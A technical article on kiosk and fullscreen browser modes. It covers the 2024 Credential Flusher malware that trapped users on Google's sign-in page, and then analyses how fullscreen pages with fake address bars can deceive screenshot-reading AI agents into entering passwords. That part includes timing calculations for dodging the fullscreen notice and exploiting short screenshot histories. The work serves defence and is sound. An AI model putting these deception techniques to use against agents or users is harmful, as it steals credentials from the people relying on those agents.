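Kiosk mode removes the address bar before any page loads, so a page in a kiosk window fills the screen without a click, a fullscreen call or a notice. An ordinary page can't start kiosk mode, but a program on the computer can. In 2024, criminals used such a program to keep people on Google's real sign-in page until they typed their passwords.

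### How kiosk mode starts

Firefox starts in kiosk mode when the option `--kiosk` is added after the browser's name on the command line. Mozilla's *Enterprise Policies* gives the example `firefox --kiosk 'https://example.com/my-dashboard'`, which opens Firefox with that page filling the screen. Edge also uses `--kiosk`.

On a public terminal, the operating system usually has to do this by itself. Windows does it with Assigned Access, which limits an account to the programs an administrator has chosen. The sample configuration in Microsoft's *Quickstart* logs in to an account automatically, launches Edge with the kiosk option and sets Ctrl+A as the shortcut for leaving the kiosk session. An organisation can send the same configuration to its machines as a device policy. Edge's own options are not enough for an unattended terminal because, as Microsoft notes, they don't reopen the browser after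 someone closes it.

A page can't do any of this itself because the browser reads these options when it starts, before any page's script runs. But a page can persuade a person to do it. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes the ClickFix technique, in which a website tricks visitors into pasting a command into the Windows Run box or a terminal. The command runs the attacker's script, which could then start the browser in kiosk mode.

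### What the browser leaves out

Chrome normally shows a notice when the user turns on browser fullscreen. Chromium omits it in kiosk mode because, according to a comment in the code, the developers "always want to be fullscreen" there. The exception doesn't apply on Macs, where the code treats kiosk mode as unavailable. Omitting the notice makes sense for an airport departures board, where exit instructions would cover flight information and, as text/plain points out, there may be no mouse or keyboard to dismiss them.

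In kiosk mode, Chrome omits only the message for browser fullscreen. The same function first checks whether a page has requested fullscreen or pointer lock, with no exception for kiosks. If a page in a kiosk calls requestFullscreen(), Chrome should therefore still choose the usual notice, including the site's name. A deceptive page doesn't need to make that call, since it already has the whole screen.

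Firefox's kiosk mode hides the address bar and other controls, as well as the destination that normally appears when the mouse rests on a link, according to Mozilla. Users therefore can't check an address before or after following a link. Update notifications and restart prompts still appear, and developer tools still work unless the operator disables them by policy.

Mozilla describes the purpose of Firefox's kiosk mode as protecting the kiosk from its users, but text/plain warns that Edge's kiosk mode is "not considered a security boundary" because a person at the machine has many ways out. Neither mode is designed to protect the user from whoever started it.

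### The credential flusher

On 11 September 2024, the malware researchers at OALABS published a note on a technique that they named Credential Flusher. IT Brew's *Hackers are tapping a new technique to trick Chrome users* (2024) quotes the note, and CyberInsider's *New AutoIt malware forces users to surrender credentials in kiosk mode* dates the discovery to 22 August. The attack goes as follows:

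1. Amadey, a program that installs other malware, gets onto a Windows computer, for example through a phishing email or a download from a compromised site.
2. Amadey downloads StealC, which steals saved passwords, and a script written in AutoIt, a language for automating Windows.
3. The script looks for a browser such as Chrome, Edge or Brave and opens it in kiosk mode on Google's sign-in page.
4. The user presses Escape and F11, and nothing happens.
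5. The user signs in, hoping to get rid of the window, and saves the password when the browser offers.
6. StealC takes the password from the browser's store and sends it to the attacker.

Lombardo, who retold OALABS's analysis for the site Security Affairs, says the sign-in page was genuine. SC Media's *Novel malware attack conducts kiosk mode credential theft* instead describes a page for changing a Google password. Both may be right, since Google could ask for a sign-in before allowing the change. Either way, the address belonged to Google, so a user who brought back the address bar and checked it would have found nothing wrong.

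The attack used the missing controls to get victims to enter their credentials, where phishing would use a fake page. OALABS wrote that the tactic "annoys the victim into entering their credentials" in an attempt to close the window. Signing in to Google doesn't by itself end kiosk mode, but a user who sees no other choice may well try it.

The reports differ on what disabled the two keys. IT Brew says kiosk mode did, while Lombardo and CyberInsider say the script did. The script may have been a precaution, because kiosk mode is meant to stay fullscreen anyway.

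Step 5 is the weakest part of the attack, since the user can refuse to save the password. Lombardo says only that the attackers hope the user will accept. But Microsoft found that StealC also collects session cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. If StealC runs after the sign-in, the attackers may be able to get into the account without the password. Al Carchrie of Cado Security, speaking to IT Brew, recommended multi-factor authentication. This helps against a stolen password, but Microsoft warns that a stolen session cookie can let an attacker skip the second login step.

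The trick may work less well in Edge, whose kiosk mode opens a private window by default. Browsers normally clear a private window's data when it closes.

Encrypting the saved data didn't stop StealC either. Chromium-based browsers use App-Bound Encryption to keep other programs from reading their secrets. In the versions that Microsoft analysed, StealC starts another process in a suspended state, inserts its own code and lets the process run. The inserted code decrypts the data and writes it to a temporary file, which StealC reads and deletes. If this fails, StealC tries up to three more times.

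It isn't clear how many people the flusher caught. MalwareBazaar, a public database of malicious files, lists 1,203 files with the tag CredentialFlusher and the same icon as a sample from October 2024. One attacker can produce many files, so this count doesn't measure victims. Another sample, from 1 December, has tags that include both StealC and Amadey. Schneier (2024), in *New Windows Malware Locks Computer in Kiosk Mode*, was sure that the ploy worked often enough to be useful, but gave no figures. On 24 June 2026, Microsoft, Europol and several companies announced that they had acted against more than 200 domains and internet addresses used to control Amadey and StealC. Earlier that month, Microsoft was still mapping infections by both.

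### A hostile page and a hostile program

In a page fullscreen attack, a malicious page hides the interface of a legitimate browser, whereas in the credential flusher campaign a malicious program opened the browser to a legitimate page.

| | Fake bank in page fullscreen | Credential flusher |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker's code runs | In a web page | On the computer |
| What the user sees | An imitation | Google's real page |
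| Address in the browser's records | The attacker's | Google's |
| What fills the screen | A script's call, after a click | A command-line option |
| Where the typed password goes first | To the attacker | To Google |
| What removes the threat | Closing the page | Removing the malware |

Most of the browser's defences don't apply to the attack in the second column. The required click and the permission for embedded frames only restrict a page's request for fullscreen, which Google's page never makes. The entry notice doesn't appear, and the exit gesture doesn't work because it only ends fullscreen that a page started. Checking the site's address doesn't reveal the attack, whether a person reads it from the screen or software reads it from the browser's records, because the page really is Google's. A blocklist of phishing sites would miss the attack for the same reason.

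Malware can also run the browser invisibly. Ontinue's *Living Off the Cloud* (2026) describes TWINLOOT, which launches the victim's own copy of Edge without a window, controls it through the browser's developer interface, and uses it to send traffic to Microsoft's servers. Network monitoring then records Edge contacting Microsoft, which is normal.

### Ways out through the operating system

The flusher's script left several system shortcuts working. Gandalf_The_Grey, in *Malware locks browser in kiosk mode to steal Google credentials*, a forum post that reproduces BleepingComputer's advice, lists these options:

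- Alt+F4 may close the window.
- Alt+Tab switches to another application.
- Ctrl+Shift+Esc opens Task Manager, and Ctrl+Alt+Delete gives another route to it. From there, the user can end the browser.
- Windows+R opens the Run box. The user can start a command prompt from it and stop Chrome with `taskkill /IM chrome.exe /F`.
- Holding the power button shuts the computer down, at the risk of losing unsaved work.

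These depend on Windows rather than on the browser, so they remain when the browser's controls are removed. Getting out of the window doesn't remove Amadey and StealC from the computer, so the same advice ends with restarting in Safe Mode, which loads only the essentials of Windows, and running a full antivirus scan.

Malware can also block some of these ways out. *Modular macOS Stealer Uses Kill Loops to Force Password Entry* (Mascellino, 2026) describes ClickLock, which puts similar pressure on Mac users without using kiosk mode. If the victim cancels a fake password dialog, ClickLock can repeatedly shut down the browsers, the Dock, the Terminal and Activity Monitor, the Mac's equivalent of Task Manager, for up to 83 hours. The security company Group-IB, which analysed the malware, counted at least 100 victims in 33 countries over about two months. It advises people to force the computer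 off and start it in Safe Mode instead of typing the password.

Two other malware families reported in August 2026 went back to imitation. TWINLOOT covers the screen with a copy of the Windows lock screen that includes the victim's name, account picture and wallpaper. It always rejects the first password and closes after the second, so it often collects both a mistyped password and the correct one. It doesn't block any keys. *SynkLoader* (Hutchins, 2026) describes another fake lock screen that keeps bringing itself back to the front. Pressing Alt+Tab exposes it by showing the list of open windows, which wouldn't appear on a locked computer. Typing any text as the password also dismisses it. Hutchins calls this a local version of an old browser trick and says that browsers removed the fullscreen feature behind it. However, pages can still go fullscreen after a click.

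### When a missing address bar is normal

A library terminal in kiosk mode always hides the address bar, as do the browsers without visible controls that some AI agents use, so a missing address bar is not a warning sign. This makes links to outside sites more dangerous. Suppose a library's catalogue links to a publisher's site that carries a malicious advertisement. If a visitor follows the advertisement, the new page fills the screen as the catalogue did, and the visitor sees what looks like any other change of page.

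The new page could imitate the catalogue's login form, a payment page, the terminal's start screen or the window in which the operating system asks for a password. In *Operating system framed in case of mistaken identity*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues measured how well web pages could steal computer passwords by copying such password windows, and noted that the real ones offer little evidence of being genuine. Visitors to a public terminal are unlikely to know its password, so a fake password window would mainly threaten staff, and a fake payment page would be a greater risk to visitors.

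Browser makers leave it to operators to prevent this. Mozilla says that kiosk administrators are responsible for ensuring that content can't unexpectedly take users elsewhere, and recommends using policy to limit which domains users can reach. For Edge, text/plain suggests blocking every address with the rule `*` in the URLBlocklist policy, then listing exceptions in URLAllowlist, such as `https://example.com/app`. In the library, the advertisement's link would then fail unless its address matched an exception. The same rules help stop users from browsing the computer's files, viewing a page's source code or launching other applications through special links. Microsoft's *Kiosk Browser*, a separate application for Assigned Access, also has a list of allowed addresses and can disable the navigation buttons.

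An address list doesn't check what a permitted site displays. If an attacker breaks into the catalogue, the fake login form appears at an approved address. Each outside service the kiosk needs, such as a payment company, is another place where this could happen.

Edge can limit how long a stray page stays on the screen by resetting the session after 1 to 1,440 minutes without activity. The timer defaults to five minutes in the public-browsing setup but is off by default in the fullscreen setup. Unless the operator turns it on there, the next visitor may find a fake login form that the previous visitor left open.

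Operators also have to close escape routes that don't involve web addresses. Pressing Ctrl+O or a page's "Choose file" button opens a Windows dialog that lets a user browse the disk and launch files. Disabling the AllowFileSelectionDialogs policy blocks the dialog, but people then can't upload documents. text/plain recounts a talk at a 2008 security conference in which the speaker broke out of about two dozen popular kiosk programs, each in under two minutes. Someone who breaks out and can run commands on the machine can usually undo its other restrictions, including the address list.

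## What does a screenshot-reading agent see and remember of the change?

What an agent sees when a page goes fullscreen depends on whether its developer has it capture the whole desktop or only the page. Desktop screenshots show the real address bar before the change and a fake one after it. They show the browser's fullscreen notice only if the agent takes a screenshot during the few seconds the notice is visible. Page screenshots never include the browser interface, so fullscreen removes nothing that the agent could see. The agent also needs the earlier screenshot in its input to compare the screen before and after, and some published settings keep only the last three screenshots.

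### How the agent works

The agent consists of an AI model and a program that operates the computer for it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how they work together:

1. The program sends the model the user's task and a list of available actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking and typing.
2. The model replies with one or more actions.
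3. The program carries them out in order and returns the results, including any new screenshot.
4. The model examines the results and requests more actions, until it considers the task finished.

The other large providers use much the same loop. Google's sample program returns a new screenshot after every round of actions, whereas Claude normally requests one as the last action in a group. OpenAI offers a similar tool but recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts that control the mouse and keyboard instead. One script can contain several actions or repeat an action until a condition is met.

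Grouping actions saves time, but the model may not get a screenshot until the whole group finishes. Suppose the model asks the program to click an email field, type an address, move to the next field, type a password and take a screenshot. A malicious page can use the click to fill the screen, and the program then types the password into whatever the page has put there. Anthropic tells developers to stop a group when an action fails, but that rule doesn't stop this group because the click that triggers fullscreen succeeds.

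Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns about a related problem, where the first action in a group misses its target and the rest rely on a screen that isn't there. It recommends grouping only actions that don't depend on each other's visible results, such as filling in several fields of a form. That is reasonable on a trustworthy page, but an unnoticed change of screen does the most harm when the form is a login form.

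Claude also sometimes continues without checking whether an action worked. Anthropic suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and state whether the step succeeded. This makes the model check the screen more often, but a fake login page that appears after a click on "Log in" would look like success.

### What is in the picture

Anthropic's screenshot action captures the full display. The company's example setup has no monitor attached, but the computer still draws a complete Linux desktop, with a panel and ordinary windows, on a virtual display. The agent's screenshots of Firefox therefore include its tabs and address bar. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which the agent controls a Linux desktop with a browser on a hosted machine. When a page goes fullscreen in either setup, the browser interface disappears from the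 agent's screenshots, just as it would for a person at the screen.

A page capture begins at the top left corner of the rendered page and includes no desktop or window frame, according to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide to a separate set of actions for work inside web pages. The sample programs from Google and OpenAI can also take page captures with Playwright, a library for controlling browsers. Anthropic says its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, takes screenshots through Chrome's debugger permission, so the extension probably receives page captures too.

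The fullscreen notice should also be missing from a page capture, because Chromium draws it in a separate window above the page. This is an inference from how the two features work, but Anthropic reports a similar problem with some drop-down menus. The system draws them outside the page, so the model can't see the menu it needs and appears to be failing at the task.

Developers can also run a browser "headless", without a visible window. Google's sample turns this off so that the developer can watch the agent's actions, according to a comment in the code. The model receives a page capture either way, but a person could see the notice and stop the agent only if the window is visible.

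| How the agent gets its pictures | Real address bar before fullscreen | What fullscreen removes from the picture | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop capture | Visible | The browser interface and other windows | Visible if the agent captures it in time |
| Page capture, visible browser window | Never in the picture | Nothing | Only a person at the screen can see it |
| Page capture, headless browser | Never in the picture | Nothing | Nobody can see it |

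A fake browser window drawn by a page can still deceive an agent that works from page captures. However, a page capture never includes the real address bar, so any address bar in the image must be part of the page. In a desktop capture, an address bar could be real. A model can use this difference only if it can distinguish the two kinds of capture. Even in a page capture, an address bar doesn't prove deception, because legitimate pages such as remote desktops and tutorials can also contain a browser window.

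Even when a desktop capture includes the notice, the text may be hard to read. Anthropic's sample code shrinks screenshots to at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A display of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 2.07 million, so the code multiplies each side by

√(1,150,000 / 2,073,600) ≈ 0.745

and the image becomes about 1,430 by 804 pixels. The notice's letters lose a quarter of their height. Claude can zoom in on small text, but zooming takes a new capture of that part of the screen, and by then the notice may have gone. Developers can avoid the problem with a smaller display. At 1280 by 720 pixels, a size that Anthropic recommends for desktop tasks, the code doesn't need to shrink the image.

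### When the address arrives as text

Some programs send the model the page's address as text along with a screenshot. Google's sample program reads the address from the browser and includes it with each new screenshot. In SquareX's Figma example, the text would give the attacker's address while the screenshot showed Figma's.

With Anthropic's browser tool, the program can send a list of open tabs and their addresses, which Anthropic's servers turn into text for the model. The program needs to send the list only when it changes, and the servers leave out repeats. Going fullscreen doesn't change a page's address, so the model would get no new text. It would have to rely on the entry from when the page loaded or request the list again.

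Other setups don't give the model the page's address as text. OpenAI's basic screenshot example returns only an image of the page, so the model never sees the address bar, before or after fullscreen. Anthropic's desktop tool also relies on images alone, but they show the real address bar until the page covers it.

### Does a screenshot catch the notice?

A person watches the screen continuously, whereas the agent gets a still picture every so often. Suppose the notice stays on the screen for *T* seconds and the agent takes a desktop capture every *D* seconds. If the notice appears at a random moment, the wait until the next capture is equally likely to be anything from zero to *D* seconds. The capture includes the notice if this wait is shorter than *T*, so the chance is

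min(1, *T* / *D*)

If a notice stays up for four seconds and the agent takes a screenshot every ten seconds, the chance that a screenshot catches the notice is 4/10, or 40%. The table uses the display times of Chrome's notice, including its fades, and of the notice in Firefox's 2015 design.

| Time between captures | Chrome (4.5 seconds) | Firefox (3 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 100% | 100% |
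| 5 seconds | 90% | 60% |
| 10 seconds | 45% | 30% |
| 20 seconds | 23% | 15% |

These intervals are examples, since the actual interval depends on the model, the task and how long the model reasons before each action. But Anthropic warns that computer use may be slower than a person doing the same work.

The agent's own click usually triggers fullscreen, though, so the timing is not random. Google's sample waits at least one second after each action before taking a screenshot, and an example from Anthropic waits half a second after a click. Both pauses are longer than the fade-in of Chrome's notice, so a desktop capture after either one should include the notice if the page goes fullscreen as soon as the agent clicks. Google's sample would still miss the notice because it captures the page, not the desktop.

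A malicious page can avoid this by waiting, since a click stays valid for a few seconds. Let *c* be the time from the click to the first capture, and *s* the time from the click until the page goes fullscreen. Both the first capture and the next one miss the notice if

*c* < *s* < *c* + *D* − *T*

With a first capture after one second, ten seconds between captures and a notice of 4.5 seconds, *s* can be anything between 1 and 6.5 seconds. If the browser treats a click as valid for five seconds, the page can choose any delay between one and five seconds. The page needs only a rough idea of the agent's timing, which it can estimate from the times of earlier clicks. But if *D* is shorter than *T*, no delay can hide the notice, so an agent that captures the desktop every three or four seconds will always catch Chrome's notice at least once.

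The agent can also miss the notice without any such trick. If it clicks, waits five seconds for a slow page to load and then takes its screenshot, Chrome's notice has already disappeared. The same happens if it types a long text in the same group of actions.

### How long the earlier screenshots last

The model can compare a new screenshot with an old one only if the old one is still in its input. Sample programs from Google and OpenAI continue the same conversation from one round to the next, so earlier screenshots stay in the input. But these are short demonstrations, with Google's stopping after five rounds and one of OpenAI's scripts after 20 responses.

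On longer tasks, keeping every screenshot can exceed the model's input limit. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot uses 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units used to measure a model's input. With instructions and other text included, a 200,000-token limit can fill up in well under 100 screenshots. Cua, an open-source toolkit for building such agents, lets developers set a maximum number of images, in which case it keeps only the most recent ones. One Cua example sets the maximum at three.

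If the program keeps the last *k* screenshots, each one drops out when the agent takes the *k*th screenshot after it. An image of the notice therefore lasts for *k* steps, counting the step in which it first appears. Here is how this would work in the Figma example, with *k* = 3, Chrome, a desktop capture every ten seconds, and a page that waits two seconds after the click:

| Time | What happens |
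|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The first screenshot shows the attacker's page and its real address |
| 9 seconds | The agent clicks "Log in" |
| 10 seconds | The second screenshot shows the same page, apparently still loading |
| 11 seconds | The page goes fullscreen and Chrome's notice appears |
| 15.5 seconds | The notice has disappeared |
| 20 seconds | The third screenshot shows a browser with Figma's address |
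| 30 seconds | The fourth screenshot shows the same browser, and the first one drops out |
| 40 seconds | The fifth screenshot shows the same browser, and the second one drops out |

None of these screenshots shows the notice. After the screenshots at 20 and 30 seconds, the model's input still includes the attacker's real address in one image and Figma's in another. From 40 seconds onwards, every image in the input shows the fake browser. A model given the last *k* screenshots can compare the two addresses in *k* − 1 decisions, so a model given only the current screenshot cannot compare them at all.

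In this example, the agent would probably type the password during those two decisions, so even three screenshots could be enough to expose the fake in time. But the model would have to compare the addresses without being prompted, after clicking "Log in" on what looked like Figma's website and getting the Figma login page it expected. The short history does more harm later, when the agent may work in the attacker's browser for hundreds of steps with nothing to compare it to.

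### Deleting screenshots in batches

Deleting one screenshot at every step adds expense, because AI providers charge less for input that begins the same way as an earlier request, and deleting an old image changes that beginning. Anthropic therefore suggests letting screenshots accumulate, then removing 25 at a time and keeping the most recent three. A screenshot then lasts for 3 to 27 further captures, depending on when the next deletion comes. At ten seconds per capture, that is 30 seconds to four and a half minutes.

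The sample code replaces each deleted image with a short placeholder and keeps the surrounding text, so if the model wrote down the site's address when it arrived, that note would remain. According to the guide, the code replaces the oldest screenshots, but when there are 29, it replaces the second to the twenty-sixth and keeps the first. This could help an agent that started in an ordinary browser window, because it would still have one picture of the real address bar, although the picture would show the address from the start of the task.

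For its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic now advises developers not to delete screenshots in this way. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and removing a screenshot invalidates all the reasoning that came after it. If a developer removes screenshots anyway, one setting lets the agent continue without that reasoning. The model would then lose both the picture of the notice and any conclusion about it that was recorded only in the reasoning.

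Agents that follow this advice keep their screenshots for longer, but not forever. Once a request contains more than 20 images, Anthropic applies a stricter size limit to each one, so developers have to shrink them, which could make an address in an old screenshot harder to read. When the input gets too long, the program replaces the history with a summary.

### Summaries and restarted tasks

In Anthropic's version of this method, a model writes a detailed summary of the conversation, and the agent continues with the summary and a few recent screenshots. Anthropic suggests doing this at about 150,000 tokens. Roughly 83 to 150 screenshots would reach that total on their own, which takes 14 to 25 minutes at one every ten seconds. Text in the conversation shortens that time.

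The suggested instructions for the summary have eight headings, including the user's instructions, the actions taken and the current state, where the application, web address and domain are optional. No heading covers whether a page is fullscreen or how the agent knows the address. If the agent is already in a fake browser, the summary might list Figma as the current site. The agent would then have a false statement in its notes, without the screenshots that could contradict it.

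The same instructions tell the model to preserve the user's full request word for word. Anthropic advises developers to put the username and password in that request if the agent has to log in. A summary could therefore preserve the password but leave out the evidence of which site is receiving it.

Restarting a task can leave the agent with a memory that doesn't match the screen. OpenAI points out that the conversation and the browser are stored separately, so continuing an old conversation doesn't restore the browser session. If the program opens a new browser, the model has old screenshots of windows that no longer exist. Starting a new conversation while the old browser is still running is more dangerous, because the fullscreen page stays open and the model's first screenshot shows the fake browser.

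People may have to start a new chat because the history is full. In *Cloud agent relatively quickly gives up on live testing*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user describes an agent that refused to continue testing after about three or four replies because it had reached a limit of 100 images and documents. The user asked for a way to remove some of them without starting "a brand new chat". An agent that starts a new chat while a page is already fullscreen has no earlier screenshot of the real address bar.

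## Which defences still work for an agent without memory of the earlier screen?

The defences that still work don't depend on the agent's screenshots. Software that reads the page's address from the browser just before the agent types a password can catch a fake bank site, however long ago the page went fullscreen. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the matching site gives similar protection. Turning fullscreen off also works for agents that capture the desktop, though it makes video and games work less well. The click required to enter fullscreen and the notice shown on entry give such an agent almost no protection, and pressing Escape helps only if the browser acts on it.

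Suppose a user asks an agent to download a statement from a bank whose site is `https://www.bank.example`. The agent follows an advertisement to a copy of the site at `https://statements.example` and clicks "Log in". The page goes fullscreen and draws the bank's site under a false address bar showing the bank's real address. It then delays the agent with a cookie banner, a choice of language and a few pages of announcements, and asks for the password ten steps after the click.

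If the agent captures the desktop every ten seconds, the click was about 100 seconds ago. An agent that keeps only its last three screenshots has none older than about 20 seconds, so every image in its input shows the bank's address.

### The agent supplies the required click

Browsers let a page enter fullscreen only after user activation, but clicks from automation software count as activation too. web-platform-tests, the test suite that browser makers share, depends on this. Its guide to automating pages, *testdriver.js Automation*, describes a click function that triggers "a user-initiated click". Another function, bless, triggers user interaction so that a script gains privileges it would otherwise lack, and the keyboard lock tests use it to enter fullscreen.

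In the mouse-click test on Searchfox, software clicks the page and then checks that the page has received user activation. The test also checks two details of timing. Mozilla's listing includes a warning of an expected problem with this test in Firefox, but doesn't show which part fails.

Automation software can skip the click. In *Add support for "userActivation" parameter to script evaluation*, jgraham described an option for running a script as if the user had just acted. Mozilla added the option in Firefox 121. A web page can't use it, because it belongs to the interface for controlling the browser from outside.

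When the agent clicks "Log in", that click lets the page go fullscreen, as do later clicks and most key presses. Requiring a click or key press before fullscreen therefore doesn't protect an agent that has to log in.

### The notice disappeared 95 seconds ago

Chrome's notice can help at the tenth step only if a screenshot captures it, the model understands it, and the image or a note about it remains available to the agent. A desktop screenshot taken just after the click could show the notice with the name `statements.example`, and an agent that keeps every screenshot could still find it later. An agent that kept only the last three lost the image about 70 seconds before the password form appeared.

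Chrome repeats the notice only after 15 minutes without input, so the agent, which acts every ten seconds, won't see it again. An agent could bring the notice back by waiting that long, but the longest pause in Anthropic's desktop tool is 300 seconds. It would need slightly more than three of these pauses before every password, which is impractical.

### Pressing Escape as a routine

An agent can press Escape before entering every password without remembering any earlier screen. Pressing Escape also doesn't give the page a new chance to go fullscreen, because it doesn't count as user activation. The web-platform-tests test *No user activation through 'Escape' key* checks that browsers follow this rule. Whether this defence works depends on how the key press reaches the browser, how long the key is held and what the agent can see afterwards.

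Anthropic's desktop tool can hold a key for up to 300 seconds, and Chrome requires Escape to be held for only 1.5 seconds when a page has locked the keyboard. Holding it for three seconds would leave a comfortable margin. The developer's program presses the key on the agent's desktop, so the browser should treat the press like one from a real keyboard. The agent has to hold Escape alone. In the optional version of the rule in Chromium's code, holding Escape with Shift or Ctrl doesn't start the timer.

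Agents that control Chrome through its debugging interface may not be able to leave fullscreen this way. Chromium lets the browser act on such a key press only if the software has supplied the operating system's code for the key and the session has permission to send input to the browser. Otherwise it marks the press "skip_if_unhandled" and sends it to the page. On Windows, if the page doesn't use a marked press, the browser ignores it (Chromium, 2012). The rule goes back to dgozman (2016), in *[DevTools] Set skip_in_browser=true for synthethic keyboard events*, who explained that these key presses were meant only for the page's content.

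A user's report suggests that the fullscreen exit ignored marked key presses, though this code doesn't directly show it. In *ChromeDriver didn't exit full screen when performing ESC key from Selenium*, Tang (2020) describes making a video fullscreen by hand and then having automation software press Escape. The page detected the key, but the video stayed fullscreen until Tang pressed Escape on the keyboard. This is one report about Chrome 81, so a developer would need to repeat the test with a current version.

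Browser makers want automated key presses to be able to end fullscreen under keyboard lock. A shared test in web-platform-tests checks that an automated long press of Escape does this and that an automated tap does not. Mozilla's listing shows expected problems in two of the test's four parts in Firefox, without specifying them.

If an automated Escape keypress reaches the page but the browser ignores it, the page can fake an exit from fullscreen without locking the keyboard. No one appears to have reported such an attack, but it follows from Tang's observation. An agent that presses Escape through the debugging interface should therefore not treat a change on the screen as proof that it has left fullscreen.

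In the bank example, suppose the agent sends a real key press but only taps Escape. If the page hasn't locked the keyboard, the real address bar appears, showing `statements.example`. If the page has locked it, the page can draw an ordinary browser window in response. An agent with the previous screenshot sees a change in both cases and can't tell them apart. An agent with only the new screenshot doesn't know whether anything changed.

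After holding Escape for three seconds, the agent can check the result from one desktop capture. Fullscreen should have ended, so the outermost address bar should be the browser's, with any address bar inside it being part of the page. This reasoning fails if an operating system dialog received the key press instead. It can also fail if the window was in kiosk mode or browser fullscreen, where holding Escape may not bring the address bar back. When it fails, the false address bar is still the outermost one, and the agent cannot tell this from a single image. With a screenshot from before the press, the agent could at least see that nothing had changed and try another check.

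In Chrome, the agent can also tap Escape three times quickly. If the page hasn't locked the keyboard, the first tap ends fullscreen. If it has, three taps within a second bring back the notice, which should name the attacker's site, and the agent then has about four and a half seconds to take a screenshot. Anthropic's tool can repeat a key press, so the agent needs only one action if the program sends the presses quickly enough. The check fails if the page has started a silent pointer lock, because Chrome then shows no notice.

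The agent should also click the password field before holding Escape, because the click gives the page another activation, which it could use to return to fullscreen. Chen (2022) worried that a page could return immediately after Escape by using what remained of the original activation, but browsers now use that up when the page first goes fullscreen. After holding Escape, the agent should take a screenshot, read the address and type without clicking again.

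Escape also closes menus and dialogs, so the routine could dismiss a legitimate login form. An agent that works from page captures learns nothing from it, because those captures never include the real address bar.

### Where clicks land during pointer lock

An agent chooses a point in its screenshot, and the program running the agent moves the system cursor there and clicks. During pointer lock, the page receives how far the cursor moved instead of its new position, and the browser sends the click to the locked element. A click aimed at the real address bar therefore won't reach it, even if the bar is visible.

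A page that adds up the movements to draw its own cursor can lose track of where an agent is pointing. Suppose the lock begins at (960, 700), and the browser returns the hidden cursor to that point after each movement so that it never reaches the edge of the screen:

| The agent aims at | Movement that the page receives | Page's calculated position |
|---|---|---|
| Lock begins | None | (960, 700) |
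| (660, 100) | (−300, −600) | (660, 100) |
| (800, 300) | (−160, −400) | (500, −300) |

The second click lands above the top of the screen. A person would see the drawn cursor drifting and correct it, but an agent that relies on coordinates would click the wrong place. A browser that moves the hidden cursor less often would cause less drift, and a page designed for agents could correct the summed movements. But an attacker who wants the agent to fill in a form has little reason to use pointer lock, since clicks work better without it.

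An agent can check for a false cursor without remembering earlier screens. Anthropic's tool can report the system cursor's position, which the agent can compare with the arrow in a screenshot. A mismatch would be suspicious, although some screenshots don't include the cursor. This check does little to help the agent decide whether to type a password, because the page receives the typed letters whether or not it has locked the pointer.

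### Turning fullscreen off

Administrators can turn off fullscreen in Edge with the FullscreenAllowed policy. According to Microsoft, disabling the policy stops users, apps and extensions from entering fullscreen and makes kiosk mode unavailable from the command line. The fake browser would then have to appear below the real address bar. At the tenth step, a desktop capture would show the real address, `statements.example`, at the top and the fake one, `www.bank.example`, further down, so the agent would not need an earlier image.

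Microsoft's description of the policy doesn't mention ordinary web pages separately, so a developer should confirm that the policy stops a page's requestFullscreen() call from hiding the address bar before relying on it. Chromium has had a similar policy since 2013, when bartfab's *Add policy for fullscreen mode; disallow fullscreen in public sessions* introduced it and used it to turn fullscreen off on shared computers.

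If fullscreen were disabled, people would lose fullscreen video, presentations and games. An agent would lose less, because a screenshot of a video in a window contains the same picture at a smaller size. Under the WHATWG standard, a site can check whether fullscreen is available and hide its fullscreen button if it isn't. Sites that require fullscreen, as some online exams do, might not work. Remote desktops in a browser tab would also lose keyboard lock, which works only in fullscreen.

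The policy doesn't help an agent that works from page captures, and it doesn't stop an attacker from registering a domain that looks like the bank's. The agent also has to know that only the outermost address bar counts.

### Blocking only the locks

An operator could leave fullscreen enabled and block keyboard lock, so that a short press of Escape always ends fullscreen. WHATWG allows but doesn't require browsers to offer a setting that ignores keyboard lock on one site or on all sites, and asks them to hide the choice from pages. Blocking keyboard lock would make remote desktops and games that rely on it harder to use.

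Chrome DevTools, the reference for Chrome's debugging commands, lists keyboard lock and pointer lock among the permissions that automation software can control. The command `Browser.setPermission` can set a permission to "denied" for one origin or for all origins. However, Chromium grants keyboard lock without asking while its permission prompt is off, so denying keyboard lock might have no effect at present. The command can't block ordinary fullscreen, because its fullscreen permission covers only fullscreen that a page enters without a click.

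### Asking the browser for the address

The program that runs the agent can get the page's address from the browser without using a screenshot. W3C's *WebDriver BiDi*, a draft standard for controlling browsers from outside, has commands for this. At the tenth step of the bank example, the answers would be:

| Question | Command | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has a page gone fullscreen? | `browser.getClientWindows`, field "state" | "fullscreen" |
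| Can the window receive typing? | `browser.getClientWindows`, field "active" | true |
| Which page is open? | `browsingContext.getTree`, field "url" | `https://statements.example/` |

The address is more useful than the window state. A genuine video also makes a window fullscreen, and a fake bank is just as dangerous in an ordinary window. The program should let the agent type the password only if

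(scheme, host, port) of the open page = (scheme, host, port) stored for the bank.

In the example, the host names differ, so the program refuses. It has to compare each part separately instead of searching the address for the bank's name, because the address that W3C's command returns includes everything after a # sign. An attacker could pass such a search with `https://statements.example/#www.bank.example`.

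The stored origin has to come from the user or another source the attacker couldn't influence. If the program takes it from a screenshot or the agent's own summary, it may store the false address, or the attacker's real address as the bank's.

This check can fail in several other ways:

- The password field may be in a frame from another site. W3C's command also lists the addresses of frames, so the program can check the one that contains the field.
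- A different window may be in front, such as a fake login window drawn by malware. The "active" field helps here, because it shows whether the browser window can receive keyboard input from the operating system.
- The page may change between the check and the typing. The program should check immediately before it types, even in the middle of a group of actions. Developers who use Anthropic's tool can also set `disable_parallel_tool_use` so that the model requests only one action at a time.
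- An attacker may have broken into the bank's own site, in which case the address is correct.

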